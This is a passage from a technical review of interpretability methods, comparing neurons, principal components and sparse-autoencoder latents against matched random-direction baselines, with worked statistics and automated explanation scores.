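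The modified ResNet-50 behaved as the theorem suggests, but both networks without the ReLU had far fewer detectors than the standard one, whichever axes were used. Removing the ReLU seems to have removed the neurons' advantage without making random directions as good as the standard network's neurons. The modified network still classified 76.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the shortage of detectors.

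The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If its axes were arbitrary, the neuron basis would be like one more random rotation, and rotating it further would make no systematic difference. A consistent rise would mean that the axes are special but align with labelled concepts less well than random ones do. The share also tended to rise in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50, a result Godfrey and colleagues call surprising.

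Other details of training also affect the alignment. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from several random starting points and got similar numbers of detectors each time. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations to a standard mean and spread during training, lowered the number considerably. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. The symmetry analysis by Godfrey and colleagues offers little direct support for this, because it shows that batch normalisation adds freedom to rescale individual neurons but not to mix them. Zhou and colleagues could still be right about how training proceeds, which that analysis does not cover.

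### Preferred axes in transformers

The MLP neurons in a transformer have preferred axes by design, like the neurons in AlexNet. Many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU, but this does not necessarily weaken the argument. For example, Godfrey and colleagues found that the only symmetries of the S-shaped logistic function are reorderings of the neurons.

Trained transformers have unusual axes in the residual stream, even though the stream, like the modified ResNet-50, should have no preferred axes. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This would hardly ever happen if the model's directions were unrelated to the axes, because in a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature along a random direction puts only about 1/√1,280, or 1/36, of its size on each axis.

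In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause using a language model with 200 million parameters. They first confirmed the effect by showing that, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 axes reached an absolute value above 6 at least once on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

Elhage and colleagues then measured the effect using kurtosis, which doesn't require a cut-off. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is large when a few values lie far from the mean, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. They argue that a token's activations should have a kurtosis near 3 if the model has no preferred axes, because the coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like draws from a normal distribution.

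For example, take 1,279 values with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, plus one value of 20. Their kurtosis is about 74. After a random rotation, the value of 20 contributes only about 0.6 to each axis, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The real model behaved like this. Its kurtosis was far above 3 in the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. (The test works in only one direction, since a kurtosis of 3 could also occur with preferred axes if the features themselves had normally distributed strengths.)

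Elhage and colleagues tested possible causes one at a time. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block, depends slightly on the axes. When they replaced it with a version that doesn't, the large values remained. They also considered whether the limited precision of stored numbers might favour putting large and small values on separate axes. Rotating the finished model's stream and adjusting its weights to match hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against this explanation.

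Another experiment built random rotations into the model before training. In one version, every block read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same fixed rotation. In another, each read and write had its own. Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need preferred axes in its residual stream. With a shared rotation, the large values disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the axes that the blocks used internally. With separate rotations, they nearly disappeared there too. The large values seem to build up when all the blocks work in the same axes.

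That left Adam, the algorithm that trains most transformers. Adam divides each weight's gradient (the slope that determines which way to adjust the weight) by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Because it does this separately for every weight, it depends on the axes, as ReLU does. On its first step, Adam turns a gradient of (3, 1) into a step proportional to (1, 1). If we first rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.4, 2.8), which Adam also turns into (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives about (1.4, 0), so the same gradient produces a different step. Elhage and colleagues concluded by elimination that Adam was the probable cause, but did not claim to have proved it.

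Adam might also have contributed to the odd result in ConvNeXt, whose developers trained it with a variant of Adam. Godfrey and colleagues trained their modified ResNet-50 using gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike, and the share of detectors at the block's output stayed flat. This explanation is speculative because the two networks differ in many other ways, and the optimiser cannot explain the rise inside the modified ResNet-50.

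A preferred axis in the residual stream may not be meaningful. Kurtosis measures how unevenly a token's activation is spread over the axes, and a coordinate can have enormous values without representing anything a person would recognise. But high kurtosis does mean that single axes are not interchangeable with random directions. A researcher who compares the two may be comparing a coordinate that has very large values with a mixture of coordinates that includes only a small part of those values.

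### Principal components against neurons

Neurons can beat random axes and still be a poor choice of axes to interpret. Bau and colleagues noted in 2017 that a concept often aligns with a combination of neurons, which their procedure does not search for. The rotation test compares neurons only with random axes, not with axes that an algorithm has fitted to the data.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in AlexNet in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, using principal components, which are perpendicular axes fitted to the activations. The first component points in the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later component points in the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Like a random rotation, a full set of principal components loses no information.

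The researchers illustrated each neuron or principal component with a row of images running from one end of its axis to the other. They showed 22 participants two versions of a row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked which showed a coherent transition from left to right. A participant who saw no pattern would be right half the time. In every layer of AlexNet, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

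This task measures interpretability in a different sense from Network Dissection. A participant can recognise a smooth change, say from dark textures to bright ones, without having a word for it, and Broden may have no label for it either. The task also favours axes with a lot of variation. If the activations hardly vary along an axis, the images in its row may differ mostly in unrelated ways, which makes the correct order hard to spot. The study used the components and neurons with the highest variance, and the leading components have more variance than any neuron can. Some of the components' advantage may therefore come from their variance rather than from a better match to concepts.

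Dey and colleagues also asked how many axes a researcher would have to study to cover most of what a layer does. In the first fully connected layer, 80% of the variance is captured by 42 principal components or by the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. No set of 42 perpendicular axes can capture more variance than the top 42 principal components, so the neurons could not have done better, but the gap did not have to be this large. Randomly chosen perpendicular axes would need, on average, about 80% of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 3,280 axes. By this measure, the neurons are much closer to random axes than to principal components.

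Removing axes gave a similar result. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet faster than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. So the components capture variation that the network uses. But removing a component also takes away more of the activations than removing a neuron does, which would explain some of the larger drop in accuracy.

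Principal components are limited because they must be perpendicular and a layer can have no more of them than it has neurons. If superposition is right, that is too few to give each feature its own axis. Sparse autoencoders drop both restrictions, but this makes it harder to choose a fair random baseline for them.

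## How random directions are drawn and matched

No random direction shares every property of an SAE latent except its meaning, so researchers have to decide which properties to hold fixed. The main recipes are:

| Recipe | Procedure | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic direction | Draw n entries from a normal distribution, then scale the vector to length one | Length only |
| Rotated basis | Turn all n neuron axes with one random orthogonal matrix | Length, and the right angles between axes |
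| Covariance-matched direction | Draw from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations, then scale | The tendency to follow high-variance directions |
| Difference of activations | Subtract the activations on one random text from those on another, then scale | The same tendency, plus any clustering in real activations |
| Mixture of learned features | Add up randomly chosen decoder vectors with realistic strengths | The SAE's own directions, and how many are active at once |
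| Shuffled direction | Repeat the procedure that produced the chosen direction, with the labels scrambled | The data and the fitting procedure |
| Randomly chosen feature | Pick another latent from the same SAE | Whatever SAE latents have in common |

### Isotropic directions and rotated bases

To draw an isotropic direction, a researcher fills a vector with n independent draws from a standard normal distribution and divides it by its length. For a rotated basis, the researcher starts from an n × n matrix of such draws, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses a matrix with only a few columns, which gives a random subspace instead of a full basis. Each axis of a rotated basis is by itself an isotropic direction, so what follows applies to both.

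Two isotropic directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If the axes are rotated so that a fixed direction u lies along the first one, the cosine between u and an isotropic direction v is v's first entry. The squares of v's n entries add up to one, and every entry has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√n, or 0.016 for n = 4,096. For that n, about one draw in 700 has a cosine beyond ±0.05. Measurements agree with this formula. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found a standard deviation of 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, whose residual stream has 5,120 axes. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a spread of about 0.02 for Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560.

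So an isotropic direction contains almost nothing of the direction under test, which is what one wants from a control. But it also contains almost nothing of any other particular direction, including those in which the activations vary most. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, let λ_i be the variance along the i-th principal component, and let c_i be the cosine between v and that component. The variance of the scores on v is

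$$v^\top \Sigma v = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$$

Each c_i² averages 1/n, so the expected variance is tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of all the λ_i. This equals the average variance across neurons. Isotropic directions therefore match neurons in average variance, but they probably don't match directions that an algorithm has fitted to the data.

### Covariance-matched directions

The covariance-matched recipe draws a vector g from N(0, Σ), a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, and then scales it to length one. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, estimated Σ from 100,000 tokens of web text. Before scaling, g's squared component along the i-th principal component averages λ_i. It follows that gᵀΣg averages tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared λ_i, and that the squared length of g averages tr(Σ). The variance along the scaled direction is therefore roughly

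$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along each of ten principal components and 1 along each of the other 990. Then tr(Σ) is 1,990, and the expected variance along an isotropic direction is 1.99. For a covariance-matched direction, the formula gives 100,990/1,990, or roughly 50. The exact average is about 48, because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. An isotropic direction has on average 1% of its squared length in the ten high-variance components, while a covariance-matched one has nearly half. About 90% of isotropic draws have a variance between 1.4 and 2.8, so drawing more of them is unlikely to produce one with a variance near 50.

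Activations thus vary little along most isotropic random directions, so other directions can easily capture more variance. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction fitted to human ratings captured between 1.6% and 4.8% of the total variance, depending on the representation. It exceeded all 500 random directions, whose average share was between 0.05% and 0.26%. But a random direction in an n-dimensional space is expected to capture 1/n of the variance, so these averages are what we would expect in spaces with roughly 400 to 2,000 dimensions. Any direction with a fair amount of variance would have exceeded them, even if it were unrelated to the ratings.

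A direction can also seem meaningless just because activations vary little along it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much an MLP block amplifies or shrinks what the residual stream holds along a direction, with negative values for shrinking. The median was −0.19 for concept vectors and −0.34 for random directions. Much of this gap may come from differences in variance, rather than from the block preserving concepts and suppressing noise. Directions for particular marker words aren't random, but activations vary little along them too, and they scored about the same as random directions.

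Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024) was an early use of covariance matching in this kind of work. It showed that pushing activations in isotropic random directions affects GPT-2 much less than pushing them toward covariance-matched random points. A better baseline later removed much of an apparent anomaly in how SAE reconstruction errors affect GPT-2.

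Covariance matching can make the baseline too hard to beat when one axis holds much of the variance. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of a direction lies inside a three-dimensional subspace fitted to moral content, on a scale from 0 to 1. To exceed 95% of covariance-matched draws, a direction had to score above 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B, but above 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B. A single axis held 59% of the variance in Qwen, so nearly all the random draws pointed along it, and so did part of the subspace. This left almost no room for a meaningful direction to score higher than the random ones.

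The participation ratio, tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), gives some warning of this problem. It estimates how many dimensions the variance effectively occupies, and dividing n by it gives the ratio between the two expected variances above. In the worked example it is about 39, and 1,000/39 is about 25, which matches the ratio of 50 to 1.99. Reblitz-Richardson found a participation ratio of 43 in OLMo but only 1.0 in Qwen. Standardising the axes (dividing each by its standard deviation) before drawing raised the Qwen figure to 39. However, the choice of correction can change the result. In one test of a direction for refusing requests, the direction was above the controls after standardising (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after removing the high-variance axes (0.21 against about 0.5).

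Covariance matching can make a random baseline stronger or weaker. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which either the decoder or the encoder vectors stayed at random values. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, covariance matching raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 when the decoder was random, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11 when the encoder was random. In a later layer, the drop with a random encoder was only from 0.56 to 0.52. The drops probably occur because matching crowds the encoder vectors around the same few directions, so many latents fire on the same tokens. For their main comparisons, the researchers used whichever method worked better for each baseline, which seems right for testing whether a trained SAE can beat a random one.

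### Directions built from real activations and learned features

Using the difference between two real activations as the direction requires no estimate of Σ, and it preserves clusters and other structure that a normal distribution would lose. Heimersheim and Mendel moved the model's current activation x toward another point y, so their direction was y − x. A step in this direction adds some of y and removes some of x, which partly erases the input. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that directions containing −x changed the model's predictions more than directions without it. They proposed instead using the difference between two activations unrelated to the current input.

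A random direction can also be the difference between two points drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. This difference has mean zero and covariance 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Scaling it to length one removes the factor of two, so this method is equivalent to the covariance-matched one. Lee and Heimersheim saw little difference in GPT-2 between this method and taking the difference between two real activations. At least for that measurement, the covariance seems to capture most of what matters about the distribution of real activations.

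Random mixtures of learned features can preserve more structure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to build artificial activations from the latents active on a real input. The simplest kept the strengths but assigned them to latents picked at random. A stricter version replaced each latent with one of the ten that fired about equally often. The strictest also chose latents whose cosines with the strongest latent matched those in the real activation. Pushing GPT-2's activations toward this last kind of mixture had the effect most similar to pushing them toward real activations. Matching strengths and firing rates is therefore not enough to make a random set of latents equivalent to a real set.

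Shuffling controls for the fitting procedure, and works well for directions that come from labelled examples. Luo and colleagues studied a steering vector made by averaging the differences d_i between the activations in N pairs of prompts, one with the desired behaviour and one without. Their shuffled control flips the sign of each difference at random:

$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

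Shuffling may not remove the original direction. If all the differences were the same vector d, every shuffled sum would be a multiple of d, and scaling would return either the steering vector or its opposite. Real differences vary, but in Qwen3-14B the cosines between shuffled and original vectors had a standard deviation of 0.58, about 40 times the value expected for isotropic random directions. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5. Using more pairs would not necessarily help, because the component along the original direction and the rest of the shuffled sum shrink at the same rate.

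### Matching length, firing rate and tuning

Adding a longer vector to a model's activations usually changes its output more, so a short random vector is an unfair control for a long learned one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows how this mismatch can go unnoticed when coefficients are equal. It compared steering with one decoder vector to steering with the sum of three, both at a coefficient of 10. The three vectors were nearly perpendicular, so their sum had a length of 1.79, and the vector added to the model was 17.9 long instead of 10. Steering with the sum had a distinct effect in three models, but this finding held only in part when the lengths were made equal.

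Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance either. Luo and colleagues instead match the KL divergence, which measures how far a push shifts the model's next-token probabilities. For a small push of strength c along v, it is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2} c^2 \, v^\top F v$$

where F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Two vectors of length one can have very different values of vᵀFv, so the researchers chose a separate c for each vector to give about the same divergence on unrelated prompts. This is a good match for testing whether a vector has a specific effect. It would be useless for testing whether learned directions disturb the model more than random ones, since it fixes the answer in advance.

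Firing rates matter most when a test checks whether a direction fires on the right text. An SAE latent fires on few tokens, but a random direction fires about half the time if any positive score counts as firing. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored features on passages written for some other feature's name, where a selective feature should fail. It counted SAE latents correct on 2% to 4% of these passages, but neurons and random directions correct on 36% to 66%. Without this check, random directions would have gotten much of their score by firing on nearly everything. A higher threshold solves the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a random dictionary with as many entries as the SAE (131,072) and calibrated it so that about the same number, roughly 123, were active on average.

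When the controls are other latents, researchers can pair each latent with one that fires about as often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used this matching to compare the accuracy of two groups of latents. The gap was 1.6 percentage points before matching and 2.5 points after the strictest matching, so the difference in firing rates had made the gap look smaller. Strict matching also required discarding 45% of the latents in one group because they had no close match. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) matches controls on average activation as well as firing rate.

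Even when random and learned vectors are matched, tuning their strengths differently can make the comparison misleading. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely worked with ordinary steering, but were competitive with learned directions on six of 11 tasks when the strength varied with the context. If the researchers had fitted these strengths only for the learned directions, they might have credited the directions with an improvement that came largely from the fitting. Luo and colleagues avoid this by setting every vector's strength with the same search, which never uses the behaviour under test.

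### Selection from many candidates

Picking the best of many candidates is also a form of tuning. If the effects of 100 learned vectors are distributed exactly like those of random vectors, the best of them will still be about 2.5 standard deviations above the random average. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests the decoder vectors of many SAE latents and records the best performer after sweeping the strength. This is a reasonable way to find out how well SAE steering can work, but a matching random control would be the best of an equal number of random vectors, with the same sweep.

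The larger the dictionary, the better its best latent will score by luck. Suppose a researcher has 100 labelled examples, half of which show some concept, and looks for the latent that best separates the two halves. A latent unrelated to the concept gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of 73,728 such latents would get about 72% right. Choosing the latent on one set of examples and testing it on another removes this advantage, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits its data for this reason.

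However, fresh data will not remove every chance match. In the worked example with 1,000 dimensions, suppose a concept lies along one of the ten high-variance components. The closest of 73,728 isotropic directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with that component, but its scores still correlate with the concept at about 0.7, because the component varies so much more than everything else the direction picks up. This correlation will persist on new examples, even though the direction was drawn at random.

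Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³²⁰ that a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, so even a huge random dictionary will essentially never contain anything that close to the feature. They also argue that with tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. These two points are compatible because a latent can correlate with a concept without having a high cosine with the corresponding feature. Chance correlations inflate any test that picks the best latent for each concept, and searching a random dictionary of the same size in the same way corrects for this.

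### The number of draws

Random directions differ from each other, so a researcher needs enough of them to see how much. Suppose r out of m random directions do at least as well as the chosen one. If the chosen direction were just another draw from the same recipe, it would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value, which is the probability of ranking at least this high by chance, is therefore

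$$p = \frac{r+1}{m+1}$$

With one random direction, the p-value cannot be below 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions, and with exactly 19, all of them must do worse than the chosen direction.

Testing one random direction on more prompts does not show how often other random directions would have an effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a single random direction from a model and found that an unwanted behaviour occurred in 42 of 100 cases, compared with 44 without any removal. This is decent evidence about that one direction. *CogBias* (2026) used 100 random directions to test steering against cognitive biases. In the case with the largest difference, the learned direction changed the bias score by −0.116 and the random ones by −0.087 on average, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.19).

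Running several tests at once requires more draws. Luo and colleagues compared their steering vector with three kinds of random direction and wanted significance at 0.01 after correcting for the three tests. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, so their first run, with 100 draws of each kind, could not give a corrected value below 3/101, or about 0.03. They then used 320 draws. None of the isotropic directions matched the steering vector's average effect, so the corrected p-value was 0.009. Four of the shuffled directions exceeded it, so the corrected p-value for that kind was 0.016. All four had a cosine above 0.8 with the steering vector.

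## Explanation scores of learned features, neurons and random directions

In AlexNet and BERT, a few similar inputs were enough to make a random direction look as meaningful as a neuron. Automated interpretability scoring is a stricter test, because a description of a direction's top inputs must also predict how the direction responds to other text. Random directions score clearly lower than SAE latents on this test, and neurons often score in between. The size of the gaps depends on which text the score covers and on whether the direction has a threshold.

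### Simulation scoring

In OpenAI's original method, simulation scoring, one language model describes a neuron and another uses the description to imitate it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to SAE latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their version has four steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the unit's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
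2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and have it write a description.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five picked at random, and have it predict the activation on every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a over all 640 tokens.

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

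Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score 0 on average. Individual scores vary a lot. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Random text would be the better test because it shows how the unit behaves in general, but most latents fire so rarely that a few hundred random tokens would contain hardly any strong activations. Mixing top and random fragments supplies strong activations, but it lets a simulator score well just by telling the two kinds of fragment apart. Suppose a direction has activations of 8 or 10 on tokens in the top fragments and 0 or 2 on tokens in the random ones. A simulator that predicts 10 for every token in the top fragments and 0 for every token in the random ones gets a correlation of 0.97, although it can't predict any of the variation within a fragment.

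In the project's early tests on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, single axes in layer 2 of the residual stream had top-and-random scores as high as those of SAE latents and higher than those of random directions. When the researchers scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the latents did better on both. Some axes had high values throughout a passage, for example one full of numbers. GPT-4's description was good enough to pick out such passages but not to predict which tokens in them had the highest values.

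A correlation also doesn't show whether a description captures what the neuron does for the model, so OpenAI tried replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The resulting score is 1 if the predictions don't change, and 0 if they change as much as when the neuron's activation is fixed at its average. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), this test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation as a reasonable proxy.

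### Directions optimised for their score

The neurons of GPT-2 XL scored poorly. In layer 10, their average top-and-random score was 0.147, where 0 is chance. This could mean that neurons are hard to describe, or that GPT-4 is bad at describing and simulating anything.

OpenAI tested this by searching for directions that are easy to describe. The search starts from a random direction, which GPT-4 describes and simulates in the usual way. The search then holds the simulated activations fixed, adjusts the direction so that its activations correlate better with them, and repeats both steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The method can therefore give high scores, and its limits are not the main reason neurons in this layer score low.

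The gap of 0.571 is less informative about neurons as such, because only the directions went through a search. If x is the list of neuron activations, Σ its covariance matrix and s the simulated activation, the direction with the highest possible correlation is the one that linear regression would give:

$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, s)$$

Each adjustment therefore moves the direction closer to a probe for the description GPT-4 has just written. A layer with thousands of neurons probably contains enough information to fit a good probe for many simple descriptions, whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. Huang and colleagues' fitted sums of neurons had the same problem, since randomly picked neurons did almost as well as matching ones. A single neuron is more comparable to an unoptimised random direction.

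### The first scores for sparse autoencoders

Cunningham and colleagues compared the latents of an SAE trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M with four baselines: the stream's 512 axes, random directions, principal components (PCA), and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions on which the scores are as far from normally distributed as possible. The SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of axes, and the comparison used 150 units of each kind.

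The latents had much higher top-and-random scores than every baseline in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they were hardly ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, but also that the problem may lie in the score. Units near the output are often easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, and GPT-4 was given only the text on which they fire.

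There is a plausible reason why ICA was the strongest baseline. Interference from many other features adds up to something close to a normal distribution, so a direction that lines up with one sparse feature should stand out by having a few very large activations and many small ones. Activations along random directions tend toward a normal distribution whatever the data look like. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak, though, because the correlation across latents between the interpretability score and measures of how lopsided or heavy-tailed the activations were was only about 0.2.

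The residual stream's own axes were no easier to interpret than random directions in this study. This matches the theoretical expectation for the stream and what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. However, the early test on layer 2 had shown a clear advantage for the axes, so the result may not hold for every layer or scoring method.

The neuron axes should be a stronger baseline in the MLP blocks. The early tests covered one MLP layer, with 2,048 neurons and an SAE of the same size. The SAE latents scored higher than both the neurons and random directions. PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons on average, although roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable.

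The MLP averages have a selection problem because the procedure skips any unit whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. Neurons and random directions rarely fail this condition, but many MLP latents never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score. The average therefore leaves out latents that rarely or never fire, which a researcher who wants to explain the whole layer also has to count.

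### Thresholds and rare firing

Unlike the baselines, SAE latents also have a threshold. Their learned offset is almost always negative, so a latent stays at zero until the input's dot product with its encoder vector is fairly large. A raw projection onto a random direction has no threshold and is positive on about half of all tokens.

Thresholding alone can produce a large gap in scores. Suppose a concept appears on 0.1% of tokens and raises the activation along some direction by four standard deviations, and that the activation is otherwise normally distributed. A simulator with a perfect description predicts 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for the rest. Its predictions have a correlation of only 0.13 with the raw activation, because nearly all the variation comes from tokens without the concept. If we subtract three standard deviations and apply a ReLU, most of that noise disappears and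 the correlation rises to 0.74, with the same direction and the same description.

The threshold matters less on a mixture of top and random fragments. If the concept makes up 5% of the tokens in the sample, the correlations are 0.66 without a threshold and 0.77 with one.

Early tests on the MLP layer of Pythia-70M showed a similar pattern. When the researchers removed the offset from the latents, the raw directions still had clearly higher top-and-random scores than neurons or random directions, but their descriptions became almost useless for predicting variation within random fragments. Adding a negative offset and a ReLU to neurons and random directions raised their scores slightly if at all. The latents' descriptions therefore depended heavily on the offset to predict activations in ordinary text.

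Cunningham and colleagues later ran a related control in the residual stream. They kept only the K strongest PCA or ICA directions active on each token, with K equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap to the SAE. The control did not include random directions, so it doesn't show how well a random dictionary would do if its entries were active as rarely as SAE latents.

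### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues tested such a dictionary using detection and fuzzing, the two scores that need less computation. Suppose the description is about the "tight end" position in American football. In detection, the judging model should accept a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, which tests the marked words, it should reject a sentence about football coaches if the marked words are "about" and "men", even though the topic is related.

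Guessing gets 50% right on either test. Scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper version of simulation. The two cheaper methods do not seem to be less accurate. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the descriptions, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

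Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 passages that activate it and 100 that do not. They drew the activating passages evenly from ten levels of activation, so a description that fits only the strongest examples scores lower. One latent fires on "buffer" and also on "buff" and "Buffy". The describing model called it the concept of a buffer when shown only the top examples, and that description scored 0.80 on fuzzing. When shown examples from the whole range, it mentioned the other words too, and the score rose to 0.95. Sampling the whole range can also make a pattern harder to find. For a latent about leftover food, the description from top examples scored 0.89 and the one from the whole range 0.57, barely above chance.

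The median scores for latents, neurons and the random dictionary were:

| Units | Model | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a random description | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of a random SAE | Gemma 2 9B | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, 256 strongest per token | Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Neurons, 32 strongest per token | Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE latents, dictionary of 16,000 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
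| SAE latents, dictionary of 131,000 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons, 256 strongest per token | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, 32 strongest per token | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE latents, dictionary of 262,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The random SAE had 131,072 isotropic encoder vectors, used the same vectors for its decoder, and kept the 50 strongest entries on each token, about as many as the trained SAEs. Its latents fired as rarely as trained ones but scored only 0.04 above a random description on fuzzing, compared with 0.25 for the trained latents, so rare firing is not enough for a high score. However, isotropic vectors are a weak baseline because activations vary so little along most of them. This dictionary also had no trained parts, unlike the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues.

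In Gemma, neurons in their best setting beat a random description by a little under half as much as the latents did on fuzzing, and by about a third as much on detection. The neuron and latent distributions overlap, with a quarter of the neurons scoring 0.70 or more on fuzzing and a quarter of the latents in the large dictionary scoring 0.67 or less. In Llama, the neurons did no better than the random SAE did in Gemma, which is surprisingly bad given that an activation function sets neuron axes apart from other directions.

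Gemma's neurons are probably most fairly compared with the latents of the smaller SAE, which has 16,000 entries, because the two fire at similar rates. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP block, so when only the 32 strongest count on each token, the average neuron fires on about 0.2% of tokens. The SAE's latents fire on roughly 0.2% to 0.3%, and they score 0.11 higher than the neurons on both tests.

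This test may be too easy for descriptions of very rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on "buffer" only in chemistry, but its description just names the word. If "buffer" occurs once in 100,000 tokens, 100 random passages of 32 tokens have only a 3% chance of containing it, so the test would almost never catch the mistake. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest using passages that activate similar latents as the non-activating examples instead. This weakness could account for some of the larger dictionary's advantage over the smaller one.

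### Similarity scores in an image network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) did less well in the image network that Klindt and colleagues studied. On their similarity score, values closer to zero mean that a direction's top images are more alike. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, directions aimed at clusters of activations averaged −0.0159, and the best SAE averaged −0.0188. The score has arbitrary units and no natural chance level, so it's hard to know whether this gap of 0.0029 is large. The underlying similarity measure predicted moderately well which images people would choose as strongly activating, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

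Klindt and colleagues also ran a test that relies less on the top images, and so favours cluster directions less. An automated judge looked at a direction's top images and picked which of two other images activated that direction more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers made the task harder by choosing both images from nearer the middle of the activation range. Accuracy fell for both neurons and cluster directions, but cluster directions stayed ahead. Their advantage was largest when the judge compared only average colours and smallest when it compared object classes, so much of what they capture may be fairly simple.

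The same study tested a small-scale version of random mixing by adding the activations of every pair of neurons and scoring the sum. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, though quite a few scored higher. Neurons that were already easy to interpret gained the least from pairing.

### Stronger neuron baselines

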